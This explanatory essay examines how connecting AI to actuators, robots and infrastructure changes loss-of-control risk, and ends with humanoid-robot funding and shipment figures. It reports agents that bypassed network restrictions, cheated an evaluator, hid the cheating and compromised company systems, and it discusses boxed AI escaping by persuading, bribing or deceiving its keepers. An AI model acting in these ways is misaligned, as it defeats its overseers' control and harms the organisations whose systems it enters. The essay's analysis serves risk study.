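# Robots, automated laboratories and infrastructure control: how physical machinery changes the risk of losing control of AI

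## How an AI decision becomes a physical effect

AI systems produce information, such as a sentence, a forecast, a route on a map or a few lines of program code. A person or a device has to turn that output into motion, heat, flow or electric current before it can have a physical effect. For most of the history of AI, a person did this. For example, a surgeon read the scan and operated, or a driver looked at the suggested route and turned the wheel.

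Robots, laboratories that customers run over the internet, and the automatic equipment in power grids and factories can now take instructions directly from software. Some researchers argue that connecting capable AI to such machinery makes people more likely to lose control of it, or makes the result worse if they do. Others doubt that AI will ever have the abilities that a loss of control would require, or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour first.

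### From output to movement

An *actuator* is a device that turns a signal into a physical effect. Motors, valves, pumps, circuit breakers and electronic door locks are all actuators. A sensor turns a physical condition into a signal. Sensors and actuators, together with a rule for choosing actions, form a *closed loop*, in which a system acts, measures the result and uses the measurement to choose its next action. A thermostat runs a closed loop, but an oven timer doesn't, because it turns the oven off after a set time whether or not the food is cooked.

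*Physical AI* is AI that senses and acts on the physical world through at least one actuator, without a person in between. This definition follows an essay by Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson announcing Convergent Robotics, a laboratory they are founding to study the risks of such systems, so they have a stake in the subject's importance. They include drones, self-driving cars and autonomous production systems as well as robots, but exclude anything that acts through human intermediaries. An AI program that adjusts a boiler is therefore physical AI, but a chatbot that talks a householder through repairing one is not.

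The related term "embodied AI" is narrower. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, apply it to systems that are grounded in the physical world and learn through perception and action, and they concede that the phrase is partly a marketing device. The wider term suits this subject better because a program that switches power lines can black out a city even if it never learns from its own actions.

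Suppose a market gardener has a language model manage the watering of a greenhouse. One decision goes like this:

1. Software sends the model the latest soil moisture, temperature and weather forecast, with an instruction to keep the tomatoes healthy and the water bill low.
2. The model outputs a line of text in an agreed format: open valve 3 for twelve minutes. So far nothing has happened in the greenhouse.
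3. A program around the model reads the line, checks that valve 3 exists and that twelve minutes is within the allowed range, and sends a command over the network.
4. A controller, which is a small dedicated computer in a box on the wall, receives the command and switches on an electrical output. It holds no information about tomatoes or bills, and it would respond identically to anyone else with the right password.
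5. Current flows through a coil in the valve. The coil's magnetic field lifts a plunger, and water pressure does the rest.
6. The soil gets wet, the moisture sensor registers the change, and the new reading goes into the model's next input.

People can add a check at almost any of these points. The range check at step 3 is software, so anyone who can rewrite that software can remove it. But a float switch that cuts the pump's power when water covers the floor works regardless of what the model outputs. Engineers call this kind of independent mechanism an interlock.

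In robots, the sequence can be shorter and much harder to read. Perlo and colleagues describe vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and predict the next piece of a movement, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Other designs hand the final step to a separate component that generates short bursts of motion. The motors receive a stream of numbers, with no text in it. Alt and colleagues note that most existing methods for checking AI were built around language, and that nobody is yet well equipped to validate actuator commands. They add that some part of a robot's AI has to run in a fast closed loop, so any monitor has to keep pace with it.

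### The jobs people hold along the way

There are at least five points at which a person can take part in running the greenhouse, and the gardener can give up any one of them while keeping the rest.

| Role | What the gardener does | What could take over that role alone |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Decides how many tomatoes to grow, and by when | A supermarket's purchasing software sends the targets |
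| Approving | Reads the proposed watering and agrees to it | A rule passes anything under fifteen minutes |
| Operating | Chooses the moment and gives the command | The model issues the command |
| Carrying out | Turns the tap by hand | An electric valve |
| Maintaining | Cleans the filters and replaces worn parts | A repair robot, if one existed that could do it |

Either the decision or the physical action can be automated first. A gardener who buys only an electric valve still decides when to open it. A gardener who follows phone alerts such as "water row 3 now" still turns the tap by hand but no longer decides when. The literature on this subject would call the second gardener a human implementer, a person who physically carries out what an AI system has decided or proposed. Warehouse workers already do roughly this kind of job. Alt and colleagues worry about a future in which badly paid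 people do whatever physical work the machines can't yet manage.

The common phrase "a human in the loop" means little unless we know the person's role. The argument that human hands act as a check on AI is about people carrying out actions, while rules requiring a person's consent before a machine acts are about people approving them, and a person can have one role without the other. Having a person nominally in a role may also achieve little. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, observed in its Preliminary Report of July that results don't improve just because a person checks the finished work, or even each stage of it. Another problem, according to Alt and colleagues, is that when machines take over a process, people lose the practical understanding needed to perform, maintain or even control it. A gardener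 who hasn't touched a tap in five years may not know whether twelve minutes of watering is too long.

### What counts as losing control

Most of the discussion uses definitions from two 2026 documents. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February with guidance from over 100 experts, describes scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate "outside of anyone's control", with regaining control "either extremely costly or impossible". The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a list of research priorities from a meeting in May, dated July, similarly describes advanced AI systems operating "outside of human control, with no clear path to regaining control".

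The Safety Report concentrates on *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the measures meant to restrain them. It sets aside *passive* loss, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer have control. The Singapore Consensus includes both.

Both documents define loss of control by whether people can regain it. A robot arm that swings wildly until a technician hits the stop button has malfunctioned, but nobody has lost control in this sense. Physical machinery matters most to this definition because it changes how hard recovery is. Resetting a program on a company's own servers is usually quick. Alt and colleagues note that shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet of robots may mean visiting warehouses, hospitals and private homes one by one, and that keeping every robot permanently online for remote shutdown creates a security vulnerability. Some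 physical effects also can't be reversed. However, a robot is a heavy object with a battery, and it can't be copied to another continent in a few seconds as a file can. Whether machinery makes recovery harder overall depends largely on the type of machinery and on who supplies its power and parts.

### Where the system sits

Bengio and colleagues argue in the Safety Report that an active loss of control needs three conditions: AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. The relevant capabilities they list include long-term planning, deception, evading oversight, making working copies of themselves, and persuading others to do or believe things, but not manual dexterity. A system with no actuators would have to use persuasion, payment or deceit to get any physical work done.

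For the deployment condition, the Safety Report singles out three features.

*Criticality* is the importance of the systems or processes the AI interacts with. Energy grids, financial systems and cloud computing platforms are the standard examples. If someone moved the greenhouse program to a town's waterworks, its criticality would increase greatly even though its code stayed the same.

*Access* means the resources and channels through which the AI can affect the world. The Safety Report gives digital examples, such as an internet connection or the ability to call outside software tools, but a cable to a chemical dosing pump is also access.

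*Permissions* are the actions the AI is authorised to take. The watering program might be allowed to make suggestions only, to act freely within limits that people have approved in advance, or to do anything its access makes possible.

Access and permission are easy to confuse. If a cable connects the system to the dosing pump but a written instruction forbids using it, the system has access without permission. This is safe as long as the model follows the instruction or some other mechanism enforces it.

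People choose all three features, and Bengio and colleagues expect commercial pressure to push them toward giving AI broader permissions and using it in critical settings. Restricting permissions takes money and time, and keeping AI out of critical settings means losing the benefits it would have brought there. The pressure seems likely to be at least as strong for physical machinery, since people buy automatic valves largely so that they don't have to walk to the greenhouse.

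### Could current systems do it?

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the Safety Report that current AI systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks". They had seen early signs of the relevant capabilities, mostly in laboratory settings, where models that tried to use them typically failed in basic ways or got caught. Agents (AI systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) still lost track of longer tasks. Models could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves to new machines, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Experts disagreed widely about the future, with some calling loss of control implausible and others giving credence to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

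The Singapore Consensus gives the same answer in July, that capabilities "remain insufficient to allow a loss of control". But it cites the Safety Report for that sentence, and the two documents share several contributors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one and sat on the steering committee of the other. It is therefore better to treat them as one assessment, made in February and repeated in July. The later document does seem to express more concern about autonomous agents online, some of which have earned cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs.

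In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions and communicated across runs that were supposed to stay separate, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it concluded that stopping these agents doesn't demonstrate that people will keep control of more capable ones.

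Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, put it more strongly. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release of 21 September, he said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". Earlier that month, in *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), he had called recent cybersecurity incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI. The panel also defines loss of control more loosely than the two earlier documents, as humans being unable to "reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". This definition doesn't require control to be hard to regain, so an episode that people eventually end can qualify.

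Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) dispute this reading in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the panel presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery, and that this draws attention away from the ordinary tool of corporate liability. They have a point, and the panel partly concedes it, acknowledging in its press release that the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. The main disagreement is over whether better practices will keep working. The panel doubts that today's safeguards will hold once agents can understand them and plan around them.

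The February assessment still holds if taken literally, because people did stop the agents. But its supporting reasons are now weaker, since agents that break into another company's live systems and try to conceal their cheating are no longer failing in basic ways in a laboratory. The incident happened entirely in software and involved no actuators. It is evidence of what agents can do and tend to do when a restriction stands in their way, but not of how much harm the same behaviour would cause with pumps or robots attached.

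### Accidents and misuse

Alt and colleagues give the example of an automated laboratory that might synthesise a hazardous compound and release it by accident, intentionally or on command. The physical outcome alone doesn't show which kind of problem caused it. The greenhouse could flood because the valve jammed open, which is an accident, or because a rival grower stole the password, which is misuse. It could also flood because the model had come to pursue high moisture readings for their own sake and had locked the gardener out of the controls. This would be a loss of control, on a very small scale, if the gardener had no practical way to regain access.

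These categories overlap. Perlo and colleagues divide physical harm into malicious and accidental, and count misaligned behaviour as accidental, alongside hardware faults and a robot that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table. In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues treat loss of control as a kind of malfunction, separate from everyday unreliability, but acknowledge that someone could deliberately build or instruct a system to escape control, which would also be misuse.

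Keeping the categories apart matters most when weighing evidence. Records of factory robots injuring workers are evidence about accidents, but they provide almost no evidence about whether an AI system would resist being switched off. Experiments in which researchers trick a robot's language model into dangerous movements demonstrate misuse. They are also some evidence about loss of control, because a misaligned model could produce the same movements unprompted, though they don't show whether any model would.

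## The argument that human hands are a check on AI

Suppose a future model did produce harmful plans without anyone tricking it. If it had no actuators, somebody would still have to carry the plans out. Alt and colleagues observe that digital intelligence acts on the physical world "only through human hands", a limit that physical AI would remove. Spelled out, the argument that this limit protects people goes as follows:

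1. An AI system without actuators can do physical work only through human implementers.
2. Implementers can refuse.
3. Implementers are slow. They sleep, travel and ask questions, which gives other people time to step in.
4. Implementers may notice what a plan is for, and tell someone.
5. An AI system that needs implementers can't do without people, so a plan that kills or starves them also defeats itself.
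6. Direct actuators weaken all four checks, because a motor carries out any valid command at once, whatever its purpose.

The conclusion is that connecting capable AI to actuators makes a loss of control more likely, or more harmful if it happens.

How much protection comes from workers refusing or questioning orders depends on the job. A gardener told to water row 3 for twelve hours instead of twelve minutes will probably query it, because the gardener can see the row, but a driver told to move a sealed drum between two warehouses has nothing to query. The delay that human workers add also varies. A self-driving lorry saves the hours that a driver spends asleep, but concrete still takes weeks to harden and tomatoes still take months to grow.

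The claim about dependence is the broadest, and it doesn't require a plot. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought to run. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. Rulers who could fund a state mainly from taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to give citizens a say. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst regimes in history relied on people, and that this reliance left those people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic human needs.

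Much of this concerns mental rather than physical work, and a company can replace its accountants without buying robots. But once software had taken over office jobs, most people would have only physical work left to offer, so physical AI would remove the remaining dependence on human workers.

People also come to depend on AI. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to stop an AI system and still find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. Backup systems, staff who still know the old methods and practice in switching over all make stopping easier. Automating the physical work makes the AI less dependent on people and people more dependent on the AI.

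### A simple model of refusal

A toy calculation shows how refusal could work as a check. The numbers are purely illustrative and come from no study.

If a harmful plan needs *n* people, any one of whom can stop it by refusing, and each refuses independently with probability *q*, the plan goes through with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*.

| Chance that each person refuses | Plan succeeds with 20 people | Plan succeeds with 5 people |
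|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 59% |
| 1% | 82% | 95% |

If each person has a one in ten chance of refusing, replacing fifteen of the twenty with machines makes the plan almost five times as likely to succeed. But the planner could instead keep all twenty people and split the work into pieces that look harmless. If this cuts each person's chance of refusing to one in a hundred, the plan succeeds 82% of the time without machines, and adding them would help little.

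For small *q* the formula is close to e^(−*nq*), so the result depends almost entirely on *nq*, the expected number of refusals. Dividing *q* by ten therefore helps the planner more than dividing *n* by four.

The weakest assumption here is that people decide independently. People who hear the same false story tend to believe it or doubt it together. Suppose that half the time the story is convincing and nobody refuses, and the other half each person refuses with probability 0.2. The average chance that a given person refuses is still 0.1, but the plan now gets past twenty people about 51% of the time instead of 12%, and past five people about 66% of the time. The fifteen extra people add much less protection than the basic formula implies, because they all believe the story when it is convincing. Hierarchy has a similar effect. If nineteen soldiers do whatever their sergeant does, only the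 sergeant's decision matters, and the plan goes through 90% of the time.

One refusal would also probably not stop the plan. A driver who turns down a delivery loses the fee to the next driver. If the planner can offer each role to a second candidate, the role goes unfilled only when both refuse, which happens one time in a hundred, and the plan's chance of success returns to 82%.

But someone who refuses may call the police, and someone who has already done their part may later work out what it was for. Delay gives people more time to do either. If other people have a 5% chance of uncovering the plan on any given day, it has a 21% chance of staying secret through thirty days of human work and a 95% chance through a single day of machine work. Human implementers therefore seem to offer the most protection when they can see what their work is for and can reach someone with the power to stop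 it, and their number matters less than the basic formula suggests.

### Soldiers who have to agree

Coups are a natural comparison because seizing a government usually takes many obedient people. Alt and colleagues call the need for individual soldiers' support the last check on a coup. They argue that with enough military automation, the number of people who must agree drops from thousands to a few decision-makers at the top.

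The refusal model overstates this check. Plotters need enough people to carry out a coup, but they don't need everyone, so they can succeed even if one soldier in ten thousand stays in barracks. Automation helps plotters by doing the work of those who would have refused.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses Chile as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover. On 11 September 1973 the Chilean military overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. Six months earlier, Allende's coalition had raised its share of the congressional vote to 44%, from 36% in 1970, but this gave him little power to stop the armed forces from defecting. According to the paper, a misaligned AI agent could conceivably orchestrate something similar one day through remote coordination.

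This example supports both sides of the argument. It shows that people who command enough force can override an elected government, but the soldiers of 1973 were all human, and enough of them obeyed. An AI that organised a coup remotely would also work through people, so it wouldn't need robots.

The history of nuclear weapons gives more support to the idea of a human check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) credits sufficient human control with avoiding a worldwide nuclear war, and asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could leave room for human disobedience. The paper expects military leaders to favour AI anyway, because AI is faster and potentially cheaper than human operators and because not adopting it may look irresponsible.

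In most of these cases, the danger is that people will misuse machines to seize power. This is relevant to loss of control because automated forces would obey whatever AI system came to command them. Plotters who had replaced their soldiers with machines would also have few people left to help them restrain that system.

### Why unpredictability seems to favour limits

Another argument for keeping AI away from actuators starts from how hard it is to predict what a very capable system will do. Vinge's principle, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, holds that less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones, at least in domains too complicated for perfect play. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, gives the standard example of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's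 moves could play at least as well by making the same moves.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned this into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person, they could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition, so Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.

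This rules out only a demanding kind of prediction. Someone who could predict nine in ten of the system's decisions would be less smart than the system but could still be very useful as a guard. A reader commenting on the Arbital entry also pointed out that a person could in principle calculate Deep Blue's exact moves on paper, though far too slowly to matter. Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random prediction remains possible. He concludes that people can make AI safer, but not 100% safe.

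Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they had good reason to expect it to win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains this with an imaginary rival called RandomBlue. On each turn, a spectator assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players, but the forecast of the result is very different, because a surprising move by Deep Blue probably has an advantage the spectator missed, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

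The same contrast matters for machinery. Engineers can often plan for random faults, which resemble RandomBlue's moves. If a valve sticks open one time in a thousand, two independent valves in series will both stick open about one time in a million. A capable system with a harmful goal would be more like Deep Blue, and its surprising command might be the one that opens both valves.

### What the computability proof leaves open

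Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, offer a more formal result. They ask whether there could be a checking program that takes any program and any input and always says correctly whether running them will harm humans. Their proof that there couldn't has four steps:

1. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single method can decide, for every program T and input I, whether T will eventually finish or run forever. Computer scientists call this the halting problem.
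2. Take any such T and I, and write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if T finishes, performs an operation called HarmHumans.
3. Running T does no harm in itself, so HaltHarm harms people exactly when T finishes.
4. A perfect harm checker could examine HaltHarm and so reveal whether T finishes. This would solve the halting problem, so a perfect harm checker can't exist.

The proof is correct, but the paper's title is much stronger than its result. Alfonseca and colleagues show that no single method can check every possible program. People may still be able to check a particular program, and the paper allows for approximate checkers with an arbitrarily small, though never zero, error rate.

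The definition of containment matters too. Alfonseca and colleagues require a strategy that blocks an action when there is reason to predict harm and allows it otherwise. A checker that blocked everything it couldn't prove safe would fail this test only because it would also block some harmless actions. Engineers already use mathematical proof on restricted kinds of program, for example in train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and climate change, where it would need the state of the world as its input. That is a serious drawback, but the objection is about usefulness and doesn't follow from the halting problem.

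The proof assumes that the superintelligence already has at least one operation that harms humans. Alfonseca and colleagues explain that running T, the Turing machine in the proof, is harmless because a Turing machine is an abstract computer with no contact with the external world. The proof therefore treats isolation as enough to make any computation safe, however unpredictable it is. This gives no reason to think that limiting what an AI can act on is futile, and if anything it supports such limits. Real computers are harder to isolate, because people read what they produce.

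Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* combines this proof with other theoretical obstacles, such as the difficulty of writing moral judgement down as rules and of proving that a self-modifying system will stay safe. Haider defines complete control as being able to predict everything an AI will do and guarantee that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. Hardly any complex technology would meet that standard. Haider recommends giving up on perfect containment and focusing on detecting and limiting bad behaviour.

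### From "we cannot predict it" to "limit what it can touch"

Limiting actuators is an old proposal. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Alfonseca and colleagues summarise, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divides methods of controlling AI into two classes. *Motivation selection* tries to give an AI safe goals. *Capability control* restricts what it can do, for example by "boxing" it (which includes limiting its sensors and actuators), running it on inferior hardware, or setting tripwires that shut it down. An advantage of boxing is that it can work without anyone knowing the AI's goals.

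For machinery, the step from unpredictability to limits is partly sound, because a limit can bound the outcome even if nobody can predict individual actions. Suppose the greenhouse tank holds 2,000 litres and refills only when the gardener opens a tap by hand. Then no sequence of commands can put more than 2,000 litres on the floor before the gardener next opens the tap. Arbital similarly concedes that unpredictability may not hold in chess-like settings if the domain is extremely simple and sufficiently closed.

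However, the same reasoning undermines the stronger conclusion that AI should have no actuators at all. If people can limit what a valve does, they can connect it to an AI without much worry. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly proposes that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. The disagreement is then about whether a given limit would hold.

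Actions that are safe one at a time can be dangerous in combination. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives an example with text. Suppose people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits, enough for 32 different answers, is harmless. To answer a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits, they ask two systems for 5 bits each. Unless they can check and score the first half before asking for the second, the combined answer may be harmful. Similarly, opening and closing a valve are both routine, but closing it suddenly on fast-moving water sends a pressure wave through the pipe that can burst the pipe.

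A bound also fails if the system has another route to the same result, and a channel to a person is the hardest route to bound. Unlike the valve, which can only open and close, a person can drive, dig, weld, hire other people, or plug in a cable that someone deliberately left out. In this sense, human implementers are the most versatile actuators an AI could have, and they act as a check only when they use their own judgement.

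### Persuading, paying and deceiving people

The extreme case is an *Oracle*, a confined AI with no physical manipulators that only answers questions. Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that a superintelligent Oracle would still be dangerous because it could convince, bribe or trick its keepers. It might promise them a world without poverty or disease, or give them brilliant technology with a hidden flaw. It might also become so important to the economy that nobody dared turn it off.

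Armstrong's main evidence about persuasion comes from informal experiments in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and other people played its gatekeeper. Each gatekeeper would gain $10 by not letting him out, and Yudkowsky talked his way out in three of five attempts. This is surprising, but five conversations over $10 are weak evidence of how trained staff with a great deal to lose would behave. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that at least one of an Oracle's possible answers would lead to its release, and describe this assumption as deliberately pessimistic.

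An AI may find it easier to pay people than to persuade them, because a paid worker doesn't need an opinion about the plan. A courier, for example, will collect a parcel for the fee. Some AI agents already earn their own cryptocurrency, so a lack of money may not limit them for long. This work would look like an ordinary job to the people doing it, so it belongs in the row of the table where refusal is unlikely.

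Defenders of the human check can reply that persuading one gatekeeper is much easier than directing thousands of people for years. Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, suggest one reason lasting manipulation might be hard. In a chaotic system, tiny uncertainties grow exponentially, which is why detailed weather simulations become useless after about ten days. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable. If so, even a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person.

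Several readers objected to this in the comments. One noted that steering doesn't require full prediction, since an expert pinball player succeeds by keeping the ball away from the chaotic parts of the table. Another said that many ordinary people are already good at manipulating others. A more hopeful reader suggested that if a weak superintelligence had to keep renewing its influence, a nature retreat might be enough to clear the victim's mind. Nobody offered measurements, and arguments from general principles can't settle how many people an AI could direct, or for how long. But none of these replies supports relying only on people's refusal to cooperate.

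### Reaching machinery through networks

An AI without robots may still reach physical equipment over a computer network, and it could do serious financial damage without any physical step. The point about equipment is partly a matter of definition, because a pump that an intruder can operate online is an actuator whether or not its owner meant to connect it to AI. Even so, counting robots is a poor way to measure the danger because it misses such equipment. The count should include every actuator the system can reach, even those it has no permission to use.

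Systems can also gain access that nobody gave them, as happened in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. A report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, traces how the agents worked together (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

Those agents got past restrictions in software. A missing cable is a physical obstacle, and Armstrong prefers "dumb" precautions for this reason. He writes that an Oracle could conceivably hack an extremely advanced lock using a blinking light, but couldn't kick down a wall without limbs. An AI can't reach a pump with no network connection until a person connects it, so the human implementer still matters a great deal in such cases.

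### How far limits can go

Armstrong concludes that physical limits help but aren't enough, and he would use them in every case. He would put the Oracle in a sealed box, perhaps a Faraday cage to block radio signals, with no manipulators and little or no control over moving parts. Its keepers could surround the box with explosives and bury it in a concrete bunker. If the system were well designed, the Oracle could escape only through social engineering, or manipulating people. An AI with access to a manufacturing base would have many clever ways to escape physically, and Armstrong calls removing these "a definite achievement".

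Armstrong and O'Rourke later tried to deal with manipulation by changing what an Oracle gains from its answers. Their *counterfactual Oracle* can earn a reward only on rare, randomly chosen occasions when nobody reads its answer. On those occasions an automatic system hides the answer, waits to see what happens in the world, and scores the prediction. The rest of the time the Oracle receives zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. In symbols, the reward is

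R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, and S scores the answer o against the true value F. A manipulative answer earns nothing when people read it, and it can't influence them when they don't.

The idea was tested on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed the result, because investors and customers reacted to it. For example, a company that would otherwise have made a profit of 6 made 7.8 when the published forecast was 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. The experiment illustrates how even an honest answer can affect events through the people who read it, but it is too simple to show that a powerful AI would be safe.

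The design also suits only questions that a machine can score later, such as what a share price will be in three months. It wouldn't suit the greenhouse, where the system runs in a closed loop and every output is supposed to have an effect. Most of the protection that Armstrong and O'Rourke offer comes from restricting an AI to answering questions, but people who buy robots and automatic valves want it to act as well.

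### A necessary condition or an amplifier?

An AI without machinery of its own could still do serious physical harm by persuading or paying people to do the work, or by using equipment it reached over a network. The argument therefore fails if it claims that such machinery is necessary. Direct control of machinery does increase the risk, because it makes a plan more likely to succeed when people would otherwise have refused or raised the alarm, and it leaves less time for anyone to intervene.

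How much replacing people matters depends on what they were contributing. A soldier can see the crowd and may refuse to fire, so replacing soldiers removes a real check. Replacing a warehouse worker who moves sealed boxes on a computer's instructions has little immediate effect, but it adds to the gradual loss of dependence on people that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

AI systems would need actuators to operate entirely without people. An AI that persuaded or paid people to repair its hardware would depend on a large workforce staying alive, fed and willing for as long as the hardware needed repair. Only machines that could maintain and replace one another would end that dependence. But people could lose control well before then. In one scenario from Kulveit and colleagues, people keep their wealth and the economy grows quickly, but their influence over what it produces steadily declines.

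## Humanoid robots: money, numbers and abilities since 2024

Replacing human implementers altogether would take machines that can do many different jobs in places built for people. Humanoid robots are the most direct attempt to build such machines. They have two arms and a roughly human shape, usually with legs, though market researchers also count some with wheels. Since 2024, investors have put billions of dollars into them, and Chinese factories have begun shipping them by the thousand. Most so far entertain people, greet visitors or collect training data.

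### Where the money went

The usual source for investment totals is F-Prime's *State of Robotics 2026* (2026). F-Prime is a venture capital firm that owns stakes in robotics companies, so it benefits when the field looks healthy. Its March report covers the Americas, Europe and Israel, but not China. *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion* (Faisal, 2026) reported the firm's later figures in November.

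| Year | All robotics | Humanoids and robot foundation models |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $18.9 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 2022 | $13.0 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 2023 | $8.5 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 2024 | $19.9 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 2025 | $20.4 billion (March figure), $22.1 billion (November figure) | $6.1 billion |
| 2026 | $50.7 billion by the end of September, $60.7 billion projected | – |

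The 2026 projection probably leaves out China, as F-Prime's narrower count does. Faisal calls these totals global, but the figures for 2022 to 2024 are identical to F-Prime's.

Most of this money did not go to humanoids. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, raised $5.6 billion in 2024, about half of that year's increase. It raised another $16 billion early in 2026, nearly a third of the total by the end of September. Defence robotics received $6.3 billion in 2025, slightly more than the figure in the right-hand column for that year.

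That column still grew about twentyfold in two years. It covers both companies that build humanoids and companies that build *robot foundation models*, which are large models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The State of AI project, which had predicted that humanoid funding would trail off, counted about $3 billion for humanoids alone in 2025, up from $1.4 billion in 2024. If the two counts are comparable, roughly half of the $6.1 billion F-Prime counted went to companies working mainly on the models.

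Much of the growth comes from a few very large deals. Figure, an American humanoid maker, raised more than $1 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $39 billion. Faisal lists $1.4 billion for Skild AI and $1 billion for Physical Intelligence, both of which develop foundation models. According to F-Prime, rounds of $50 million or more account for all of the increase since 2023, while smaller rounds have stayed flat for five years.

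Other trackers give different totals. PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* reports $27.6 billion across 1,009 deals in 2025, although F-Prime uses PitchBook's data. Prosus Ventures (2026), another investor, counted $55 billion worldwide by August 2026 and expected $89 billion for the year. The totals probably differ because each tracker includes different countries and kinds of machine. Nobody disputes that 2026 is a record year.

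Liao (2026) reported in *China robot capital surges past US in global VC boom* that Chinese robotics investment had overtaken American investment. The Chinese state is behind much of this investment. The country's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 puts robotics at the center of its industrial system, according to *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. In March 2025 the government also announced a venture fund meant to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan, about $138 billion, from local governments and private investors over 20 years. The fund covers AI and other advanced technology as well as robotics, so the figure isn't comparable with F-Prime's.

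According to an account carried by Puresource News, Chinese orders for humanoids totalled over 2 billion yuan in 2025, and most came from state-owned firms that wanted them for power plants, data centres and entertainment venues. The government warned of a possible bubble that year because commercial use was lagging, according to the same account.

### How many robots there are

Makers shipped over 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026). They shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the total for the first nine months to more than 38,000, according to Counterpoint figures reported in Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Three Chinese companies, AgiBot, Unitree and UBTECH, shipped about 75% of the third-quarter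 total.

These numbers are uncertain. For the first half of the year, TechNode (2026) reported a rival estimate of about 19,100 worldwide. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports an industry alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, cites an industry report with the highest figure, over 40,000 from China. Chinese industry bodies have a motive to count generously, but definitions also seem to differ. The research firm IDC gives China 77.9% of world shipments (TechNode, *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1*, 2026), while two of the other counts give it 97%, so they are probably not counting the same machines.

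These figures are all small compared with the number of robots already in factories. About 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, and factories installed more than 600,000 of them that year, according to The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026). Estimates of humanoid shipments in 2025 range from about 13,000, which Fortune (2026) attributes to the research firm Omdia, to more than 18,000, according to IDC (2026). Adding Counterpoint's 38,000 for 2026 gives between 50,000 and 60,000 humanoids, or about 1% of the number of industrial robots in operation. IDC forecasts shipments of over 510,000 humanoids in 2030, which would still be fewer than the industrial robots installed in 2025.

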